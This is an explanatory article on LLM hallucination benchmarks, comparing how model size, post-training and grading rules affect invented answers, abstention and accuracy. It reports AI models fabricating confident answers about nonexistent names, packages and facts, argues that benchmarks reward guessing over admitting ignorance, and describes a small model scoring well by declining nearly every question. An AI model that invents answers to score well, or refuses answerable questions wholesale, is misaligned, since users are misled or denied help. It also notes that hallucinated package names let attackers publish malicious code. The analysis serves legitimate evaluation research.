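Most of the architecture experiments scored only correct answers, so a model that declined to answer scored no better than one that made something up. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that Jackson and colleagues released in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and scores an abstention as zero. Among models of known size, the larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less when they didn't have the answer. In September 2026, the model with the lowest hallucination rate had only a billion parameters and had declined to answer almost every question.

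### How the test works

The 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, mathematics and engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources. It aimed for facts that only an expert would know and that have one short answer, such as a name, date or number. It then rewrote or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult.

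Models answer from memory, without documents or search. In the prompt, Jackson and colleagues ask for the answer alone and tell the model to be clear if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. They do not mention how many points they deduct for a wrong answer. They use another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade the replies because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did.

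The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

Some grading rules affect what counts as a hallucination. If a model says it does not know who proposed an idea but suggests two possible names, the grader records an abstention, even though one of the names must be wrong. If it gives a software version as "1.5" when the reference answer is "1.5.0", the grader records a wrong answer, though few people would call it an invention. A model's phrasing habits can therefore change its hallucination rate a little. Chance matters less, because the sampling error on 6,000 questions is about one percentage point and scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the test ten times on a sample of models.

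All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. GPT-5 helped write the questions, which might favor models from the same family, although GPT-5 itself did not do especially well.

### Two models that are wrong equally often when they answer

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows four of the 36. The first two columns are published figures, and the other two are calculated from them.

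| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, but also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or 49% of the whole test. Haiku answered 16% correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, or 22% of the test. The lowest attempt rate at launch was 42%, almost certainly Haiku's, since the next lowest was 65%.

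The last column shows that, on the questions each model answered, Haiku was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Haiku's published hallucination rate is a third of GPT-5's because it gave far fewer answers.

The two models' ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. With one point off for each wrong answer, Haiku scores about −6 and GPT-5 about −10. With half a point off, which Jackson and colleagues mention as a possible change, GPT-5 would lead by about 14 to 5. They would tie at a penalty of about 0.83 points.

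Since the index combines knowledge and behavior, it can also be written as

index = 100 × [accuracy − (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate]

A model scores above zero only if its hallucination rate is below accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy). That limit was 64% for GPT-5 and 19% for Haiku. A model that answers fewer questions correctly has to decline a much larger share of the rest to reach the same score.

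The index also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and the natural sciences. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in the natural sciences but sixteenth overall. A model has the same number of parameters in every subject, so these differences probably come more from the training data and from how readily each model guesses in each field.

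### What parameter count predicted

Jackson and colleagues compared scores with size only for open-weight models. Accuracy rose clearly with total parameters, as it did in Li's tests of obscure facts, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Parameter count alone was not enough to predict the index.

Two models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, scored higher on the index than other models of similar or larger size. This is probably due more to declining questions than to knowing more answers. A model that answers 10% of questions correctly scores −71 if it answers 90% of the rest wrongly and declines the others, but −17 if it answers only 30% of the rest wrongly. A model of that size could not plausibly gain enough accuracy to make up the difference.

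Large models also differed in how often they declined questions they could not answer correctly, and neither size nor general ability reliably predicted this. In the article that launched the benchmark, Jackson and colleagues reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large Chinese model, was among the most accurate open-weight models. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models on the index because its hallucination rate was only 51%, one of the lowest at the time. Llama 3.1 405B was already behind the leading models on most tests of general ability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on those tests but not on the index, because they too often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

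The paper charts released models without trying to hold training data or post-training constant, and it reports no correlation coefficients. The charts are good evidence that a buyer cannot infer a model's hallucination rate from its size, but they can't rule out that changing only a model's size would raise or lower the rate.

### The one-billion-parameter model with the lowest rate

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero on the index, and Jackson and colleagues noted that this score would have ranked it fourth of 36 at launch. They considered such behavior rare in practice, but within about six months a released model came close to declining every question.

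Artificial Analysis, the testing company where Jackson and colleagues work, runs the benchmark's leaderboard. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. The next two models, G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, had rates of 12% and 13%. Their names suggest that they have about 3 billion and 39 billion parameters.

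According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), the model scored −1 on the index and declined the vast majority of the questions. The announcement does not give its accuracy, but we can estimate an upper limit from the score and the hallucination rate of 1%. At that rate, the model answered at most about 1.5% of all questions wrongly. Its slightly negative score means that it gave fewer correct answers than wrong ones, so its accuracy was about 1% or less, which is at most about 60 of the 6,000 questions.

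A user on the download page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* asked whether the model's result was a mistake, since it seemed to beat the best models in the world. The developers replied that it was not necessarily a mistake but did not mean the model was good at retrieving knowledge. Most of the questions are too hard for a model of that size, they said, and frequent refusals can produce a low hallucination rate. They had left the result out of their own description of the model for this reason, and recommended reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered.

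The score is still useful because a small model that declines a question it cannot answer can pass it to a search engine or a larger model, while a made-up answer gives no signal that this is needed. But a test with only very hard questions can't distinguish a model that declines only the questions it cannot answer from one that declines nearly everything. A tester would also have to ask easy questions and check that the model answers them.

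Other models of about the same size behave in the opposite way, as the next table shows. The figures marked "at least" or "at most", and the rate for Qwen3.5 9B, are derived from the published scores. The results for MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5 9B come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
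| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | at most 6% | at least 89% | −89 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 billion | at most 1% | 1% | −1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | 8% | 22% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 16% | 82% | −53 |

Accuracy broadly rises with size, but the hallucination rate depends mostly on who made the model. The larger Qwen model is eleven times the size of the smaller one and has a slightly lower hallucination rate. The larger MiniCPM5 model has a rate of 22%, compared with 1% for the smaller one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because only the larger model in each pair reasoned before answering.

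MiniCPM5-2B had a much lower hallucination rate than the larger Qwen3.5 9B (22% against 82%), but the answers it gave were only somewhat more reliable. It attempted 29% of the questions and got about 70% of those wrong. Qwen3.5 9B got about 81% of its answers wrong.

The change between two OpenBMB releases is the clearest sign that the developer's choices matter. MiniCPM-V 4.6, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored −85, so it gave wrong answers to at least 85% of the questions. Its successor, MiniCPM5-1B, gave wrong answers to at most about 1.5%. It has about 23% fewer parameters, so the improvement did not come from added size.

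### Why grading encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that so many models guess rather than abstain because the tests used to rank them reward guessing.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, a model with a probability p of being right has an average score for answering of

p − (1 − p) × L

If a model has probability p of being right and a wrong answer is penalized L points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With no penalty, guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so the best strategy is to answer whenever the model is more likely than not to be right. But its prompt does not state the penalty, so a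 model could understand the instructions correctly and still lose points by answering only when it is at least 90% confident.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, which scores replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

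For the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a method that reduces hallucinations would also raise scores under ordinary grading. They asked four leading models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, generated two answers to each and used a consistency check to decide whether the model should answer or abstain. The table gives the results as shares of all questions, with the shares of wrong answers derived from the published scores.

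| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and adapted the method to it, the method raised the average score at every penalty they tried, including zero. The models were still overconfident when the question stated the penalty. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

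This experiment demonstrates the incentive but doesn't prove that it is why today's models guess, since developers don't publish enough about their post-training for outsiders to trace the cause. The argument applies to models of any size, which fits the weak link between size and hallucination rate. If it is right, models should behave differently when the leading tests change. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis had made AA-Omniscience one of the ten tests in its general Intelligence Index, which gives developers a new reason to train models to abstain.

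### One model under two instructions

Kalai and colleagues also reran their comparison of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the comparison alone provides little evidence about the effect of parameter count.

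In a second run, the researchers told the models always to make their best guess. This run is more informative because each model's size and knowledge stayed the same. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions, while its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. The instruction removed almost the whole difference in hallucination between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which answered 79.3% of questions wrongly.

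GPT-5-mini appears to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. In the first run, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. If it repeated those answers in the second run, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right. No comparable test is available for MiniCPM5-1B.

### Whether a small model can know its limits more easily

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinating. They give the example of a model that knows no Māori, and also argue that a model needs much less computation to judge how likely it is to be right than to answer correctly.

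MiniCPM5-1B confirms the argument that a very small model can avoid most false answers by abstaining. But the other models of about its size that Artificial Analysis named scored between −83 and −89, so being small does not make a model cautious. The argument is best understood as a claim about what developers could achieve with small models, not about what those models usually do.

The models' hallucination rates are hard to compare because each covers a different set of questions. Haiku's covers 84% of the test, while GPT-5's covers the 61% that it missed, which are probably harder on average.

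The effect can be large even if two models follow the same rule. Suppose both answer the questions they know and the ones that seem vaguely familiar, decline the rest, and get half of the vaguely familiar ones right. The numbers below are invented, for a test of 100 questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 10 | 50 |
| Vaguely familiar | 20 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar | 70 | 20 |
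| Right | 20 | 65 |
| Wrong | 10 | 15 |
| Abstained | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 12.5% | 43% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 33% | 19% |

By the benchmark's measure, the large model hallucinates more than three times as often as the small one, although its confidence threshold for answering is no lower. Most of the questions the small model fails to answer correctly are completely unfamiliar to it, so they are easy to decline. More of the large model's missed questions are partly familiar, which makes them harder to decline. A user would still find the large model's answers more reliable.

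The bias could also run the other way. If a small model has only partial information on many questions that a large one answers correctly, its remaining questions will include more that it is likely to guess at. A difference in rates therefore can't be read directly as a difference in caution, particularly between models whose accuracy is far apart, but the objection does not prove that large models are better than their rates suggest.

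To compare two models more fairly, a tester could take the questions that both get wrong when told to guess, then count how many each declines when allowed to. Outsiders could run this test on the 600 benchmark questions that Jackson and colleagues have published. Differences in which questions the models miss matter less when their accuracy is similar. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% correctly, so their rates of 81% and 64% probably reflect a difference in how readily they guess. Such differences also cannot explain the gap between 1% and at least 89% for two models of about a billion parameters, since both missed nearly the whole test.

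### The leading closed models in late 2026

In October 2026 the company replaced the original test with a revised one, removing questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models therefore score lower on the new version, even though they have not got worse. The hallucination rates of strong models should have changed less than their accuracy, because the hallucination rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly.

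On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. MiniCPM5-1B is no longer among the lowest three. The ranking probably no longer includes it, since dropping easy questions is very unlikely to have raised its rate from 1% to above 14%.

Gemini 4 Carbon also has the highest overall score, 54. This score and its hallucination rate imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but an overall score of 46, so it must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of about 69%. Fable therefore gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. It would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for each wrong answer were less than about half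 a point.

Argon has a lower rate than Carbon but does not appear to answer more questions correctly. Its overall score is not among the top three, so it is no higher than 46. With a rate of 4%, its accuracy is therefore at most about 48%. The low rate comes at least partly from declining questions that Carbon answers correctly.

These results are far better than those at launch, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8 and Jackson and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate at more than three times Haiku's, which would make Gemini's rate about 80% or higher. Since then, the best accuracy has risen from 39% to 68% on a harder set of questions. The lowest hallucination rate among Google's models, once among the highest of any developer's, has fallen to 4%. Larger models may account for part of the gain in accuracy, but the fall in the hallucination rate is hard to attribute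 to size because Claude Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy, still guesses wrongly on more than two thirds of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

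## Questions about things that do not exist

Any substantive answer to a question about something that does not exist is an invention, so no model can get it right by a lucky guess. Every model's hallucination rate is also calculated over the same questions. In such tests from 2025 and 2026, larger models were much better than smaller ones at spotting requests that break a known rule, but only somewhat better at spotting plausible made-up names. In two model families, a larger version invented answers far more often than a smaller one, though differences in training may be the reason.

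### Making up names that sound real

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled more than 60,000 names of nonexistent things from pieces of real names. They made terms by replacing half the words in a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and used it to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made names of entities, such as events and conferences, by joining a common pattern to a less common phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".

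They then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books, academic papers and code. They tried four ways of capitalizing each name and discarded it if it appeared even once. Some of the remaining names may still refer to something real, because Dolma is incomplete and ends in 2023. Others have a fairly obvious meaning. Levamisole is a real drug that can harm the skin, so a model that explains "levamisole dermatitis" is arguably interpreting the phrase more than inventing a disease.

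The main test has four types of question: whether the thing exists, what it means, when it dates from and where it is from. The last three presuppose that it exists. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, for example, Gemma 3 12B named a town in New York and gave the disaster a second name. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which the model does not abstain. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with one another.

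Of the six models that took the full test, Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, invented an answer to 73% of the questions, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, did so for 7%. On average, the six models wrongly said a thing existed 16% of the time when asked directly, but made up a meaning for it 33% of the time.

Further training can also change the rate a great deal without changing a model's size. On invented medical terms, the rate was 90% for Gemma 3 4B and 47% for its medical version, MedGemma 4B. But specialization does not always help. A legal version of Mistral 7B invented answers about legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model.

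### Two families in which a larger model did worse

Jung and Gonen used 1,060 of the terms and 1,200 of the entities to study the effect of model size. The table shows their published rates, averaged over the four types of question.

| Model | Parameters | Invented terms | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5% | 13% |
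| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 22% | 21% |

In Qwen3, the rate fell with each increase in size up to 14 billion parameters, but on entities the 32-billion-parameter model's rate was as high as the smallest model's. In Llama 3, the larger model's rate was twice the smaller one's on terms and four times as high on entities. With this many questions, the choice of names can't explain gaps this large.

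Most of the increase came from questions that presuppose the thing exists. When Jung and Gonen asked directly whether an entity was real, the two Llama models were wrong about equally often (7% for the smaller and 8% for the larger). When they asked where it was, the larger model made up a place 36% of the time and the smaller one 4%. In Qwen3, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the error rate from 3.5% to 8% on questions about existence and from 16% to 43% on questions about location. The larger models could usually reject a made-up entity when asked whether it existed, but they often answered as if it were real when asked where it was. The difference between larger and smaller models seems to lie more in how they answer than in the information they store.

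### The change of recipe in Qwen3

Jung and Gonen conclude that greater capacity does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. Their figures support this but don't establish that greater capacity caused the increase in hallucinations.

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by the models' developers, all sizes were pre-trained on the same collection of about 36 trillion tokens. However, post-training differed between the models below and above the size at which the hallucination rate jumped. The models with up to 14 billion parameters learned by distillation. They imitated answers from larger models, then wrote their own answers and adjusted their token probabilities to match those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship.

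Qwen3-32B was instead trained in four stages: on examples of long reasoning, on problems with checkable answers, on answering both with and without reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the same division between the flagships and the smaller models.

These stages affect how readily a model invents things. The Qwen team tested the 32-billion-parameter model on an in-house set of questions with false premises, which the model has to identify instead of making up an answer. With reasoning switched on, its score rose from 50.4 after the second stage to 61.3 after the third and 68.1 after the fourth, although its size did not change.

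The four distilled models are therefore the fairer comparison, and among them the hallucination rate fell steadily as size increased, for both terms and entities. This is some evidence that size helps, but it comes from four models in one family. The rise at 32 billion parameters could be due to size, the different recipe, or both.

If the 14-billion-parameter model had learned from Qwen3-32B, we might expect it to pick up that model's tendency to invent, but its rate of invention on entities was less than half as high. It may have learned from the flagship model instead, which Jung and Gonen did not test. They also do not say whether the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, which they do by default.

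The released model Qwen3-30B-A3B could help to separate the explanations, because it has nearly as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B but was distilled like the small models. A low hallucination rate on PhantomBench would point towards the training recipe, but not conclusively, because the model is a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active parameters.

### Which Llama models?

PhantomBench's size comparison calls both Llama models "Llama 3", a name that covers several releases. The smaller model's figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for Llama 3.1 8B, so it is almost certainly that model. The paper never identifies the release of the 70-billion-parameter model.

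In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to describe nearly 10,000 invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products. They also asked 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in training. The table shows the results for four Llama models as percentages of all questions of each type.

| Model | Treated an invented thing as real | Declined a question about a real fact | Answered it correctly |
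|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 52% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 40% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one here too, so a mismatch of releases can't fully explain the PhantomBench result. But the 405-billion-parameter model did best of all, which a comparison that stopped at 70 billion would not show.

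The gap between the two 70-billion-parameter models is larger than the gap between 8 and 70 billion parameters within Llama 3.1, which is 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B differ by 28 points, and someone who compared only those two might wrongly attribute the whole difference to size.

The increase at 70 billion parameters came almost entirely from species and medicines, whose names Bang and colleagues had made by mixing parts of real ones. The rate rose from 20% to 41% for these names but stayed at about 7% for businesses, events and products.

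Other families showed no common trend. The rate fell from 49% to 30% between Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, but was about 40% for both Gemma 2 9B and 27B. Both Mistral models accepted more than 80% of the invented things.

### Models that also decline real questions

A model can do well on invented names by declining nearly everything, as MiniCPM5-1B did on AA-Omniscience. The smallest Llama model came fairly close to this, rejecting 87% of the invented things but also declining 83% of the questions about real facts, a difference of 4 points. The 405-billion-parameter model rejected 93% of the invented things and declined 57% of the real questions, a difference of 36 points.

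The two sets of questions are not matched, because those about real facts ask for a specific detail and those about invented things mostly ask for a general description. Declining a question about a real fact is also correct when the model cannot answer it accurately. Still, the figures suggest that the largest model was much better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it could not, while the smallest tended to decline almost any question.

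PhantomBench shows a similar pattern. It compares the invented names with well-known real ones that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, which had the lowest hallucination rates of the six main models, also tended to abstain more often on the real names. Their low rates therefore come partly from a general tendency to abstain.

Jung and Gonen also tested real names that appear in Dolma 15 times or fewer. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the abstention rate on invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate on these rare names, but only 0.32 with the rate on well-known names. Testers can therefore reasonably use invented names to estimate how models handle obscure subjects, for which they often lack reliable answers. The result also suggests that models have trouble telling an obscure thing from one that doesn't exist.

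A reply that counts as an abstention can still contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific claims about something related to the invented name. In 11 of the 64, at least one of these claims was false or referred to something that does not exist, so the published rates leave out some hallucinations.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did worse on PhantomBench than most of the others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning, invented answers to 51% of the questions about entities, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to 49%. Among the six main models, only Gemma 3 12B did worse. But when asked only whether an entity existed, gpt-oss-20b was wrong 5% of the time.

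Among replies that reached a final answer, gpt-oss-20b's average rate fell from 51% at the low reasoning level to 42% at the medium level on entities, and from 47% to 29% on terms. The model often gave no final answer because it used up its permitted output while still reasoning. It finished nearly every reply at the low level, but between 25% and 98% at the medium level, depending on the type of question. At the high level, it finished so few that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

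We can check how much the missing replies matter by counting them all as inventions. On questions about what terms mean, the model finished 80% of its replies at the medium level and invented an answer in 41% of those, or 33% of all the questions. Adding the unfinished replies would raise the total to 53%, still slightly below the 55% at the low level. On questions about where terms came from, it finished only a quarter of its replies, so the apparent fall from 73% to 44% could be entirely due to which replies were missing.

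Reasoning for longer probably made this model invent less, at least for some questions. Something else must explain why reasoning models did worse than other models. Their post-training is a plausible explanation, but Jung and Gonen did not compare any reasoning model with a version of the same model that had no reasoning training.

### Programming requests that cannot be met

A programmer might ask an AI model to use a package, which is ready-made code published for others to install. If the package does not exist and the model writes instructions for it anyway, the error can become a security problem, because an attacker can register the invented name and publish harmful code under it.

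Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that no one can satisfy. Some are impossible in theory, such as counting exactly how many distinct items appear in an unlimited data stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others name plausible packages or features that do not exist. A smaller group mostly contains misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong programming language and altered versions of classic problems. The study tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on all 270 requests and on 91 similar ones that can be satisfied.

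Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained ungrounded code, even if it began with a warning that the task might be impossible. Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the other replies were sound, such as those that corrected a misspelled name.

The table gives each hallucination rate as a share of all requests of that type. The correlation is a rank correlation between total parameters and hallucination rate. It would be −1 if every larger model had a lower rate than every smaller one.

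| Type of request | Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 14–32 billion (8 models) | 80 billion or more (5 models) | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 49% | 32% | −0.71 (p = 0.002) |
| Plausible but nonexistent | 88% | 71% | 61% | −0.47 (p = 0.059) |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% | −0.43 (p = 0.083) |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if size and hallucination were unrelated. The evidence that larger models hallucinate less is strong for theoretical impossibilities but only suggestive for plausible names. With 17 models, the true difference between the two correlations could be smaller or larger than it appears.

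The groups differed in more than size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The models with up to 32 billion parameters also ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits, while the larger ones ran at full precision. Both differences could make larger models look better. Comparing Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B avoids them, because both models came out in 2024 and ran in compressed form. The 7B model hallucinated on 69% of all the impossible requests, and the 32B model on 37%.

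The models refused only once in 1,547 replies to requests that could be satisfied, so general caution does not explain their low rates here. It did partly explain the low rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Two gpt-oss models with the same rate

The study's closest comparison of sizes is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which share a family and a training recipe and have 21 and 117 billion parameters in total. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger model did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about the same on plausible names (80% against 79%). It also ran at full precision, which should have helped it if anything.

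The two models differ less in active parameters than in total parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters, so the larger one does only about 1.4 times as much computation per token. The tie shows that having many more total parameters was not enough to reduce invention here. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the active parameters increased as well.

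The very largest models were not consistently better either. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, invented code for all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion, did so for half of them and hallucinated on only 31% of plausible names overall, by far the best result. However, it reasoned at great length and reached its output limit before answering 28 of 361 prompts, some of which could be satisfied. Reasoning alone was not enough to lower the hallucination rate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size and does not reason first.

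Hallucination varied more with the prompt than with the model. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% of the variance, and differences between models for 15%. Models wrote code for a misspelled package name 14% of the time, but for a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package 94% of the time. Wording may also matter. Requests phrased as routine documentation work produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43–44% for those phrased as a casual or a learner's question. But each request appeared in only one phrasing, so the tasks themselves could explain part of that gap.

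### Recognizing a real thing and getting its details wrong

A model can also invent things about a subject that does exist. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by picking random entries from Wikidata, the public knowledge graph, and asking 25 models for a short overview of each that included three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, for instance, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

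The study's software checked each answer in two steps. It first compared the overview with the subject's Wikipedia description to see whether the model had described the right thing. If the model had, the software then checked the three facts. The models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in 55% of the answers they attempted, compared with 12% for large closed models. The difference was smaller among the answers that passed the first step, where about 52% of the facts were wrong or missing for the 8 to 32 billion parameter models and about 27% for the large closed models.

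The closed models' sizes are unknown, and these models differ from the small open ones in almost every other way. Two pairs of models, each from a single family, give a better idea of the effect of size.

| Model | Described the wrong thing, as a share of attempted answers | Facts wrong or missing, as a share of facts checked | Abstained, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 52% | 31% |
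| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 27% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 42% | 39% |

In both families, the larger model was far better at recognizing the subject, but its advantage on the details was smaller. The gpt-oss models are the same two that tied on the impossible coding tasks. The larger one evidently knows more about the world, but this did not help it recognize that a package was fictional.

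These rates are approximate. The check for the right subject agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, and the fact check counts omissions as errors, although they are not hallucinations. Still, about 40% of the larger closed models' answers contained exactly one wrong or missing fact in an otherwise correct overview, which could make errors harder for readers to notice.

### Why a missing name is hard to notice

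Together, the results suggest that size reduces invention most when a model can check a request against something it has learned. The limits that make a task impossible appear in textbooks and papers, and a larger model recalls and applies more of them. Real people and places also appear in the training text, so a larger model less often mistakes one for another. Finer details about them are rarer, and errors about those details shrink more slowly as models grow. But almost nothing in the training text states that a particular package was never published. A model can only infer this from the name being unfamiliar.

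Unfamiliarity is weak evidence unless the model knows nearly all the real names. Suppose that 95% of the names users ask about are real, and that a model recognizes half of the real ones and none of the fictional ones. The probability that an unfamiliar name is nevertheless real is

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 90%

If the model recognizes 90% of real names, the probability that an unfamiliar name is real is still 66%. It drops to 16% only when the model recognizes 99%. A model could therefore learn many more names as it grows, and a name it doesn't recognize would still probably be real.

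The five largest models invented code for 87% of the nonexistent JavaScript packages but only 15% of the nonexistent Java features. This might be because anyone can publish a JavaScript package, so no model is likely to know them all, whereas the Java features that programmers commonly use are probably fewer and better documented.

Yet even if a model takes an unfamiliar package to be real, it has no basis for inventing instructions. It could answer that it does not know how the package works, and whether it does so depends heavily on post-training, judging by the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Software can also look up the name in a public registry before anyone installs the package. Dasu and colleagues estimate that such checks could catch the 47% of hallucinations that use something nonexistent. They would miss another 43%, in which the code can run and uses only real components,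 but the comments or explanation claim that it does something impossible.

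## Answers drawn from supplied documents

When a user supplies a document, a model can read the facts instead of recalling them, so a larger model's greater knowledge should matter less. In a 2026 study of 35 open-weight models, larger models still tended to invent fewer answers, but with large exceptions. Llama 3.1 invented answers more often with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and the rate of invented answers fell by 20 and 32 percentage points in new versions of two models that had not changed in size. In summarization, size seems to help mainly among models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters.

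### Trap questions about a generated set of documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested models on computer-generated documents, using a method from *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026). A program fills a database with made-up entities and facts, then inserts them into templates to produce readable documents. Since the database holds the right answer to every question, scoring needs no human or AI judge. The models also can't have seen these documents in training.

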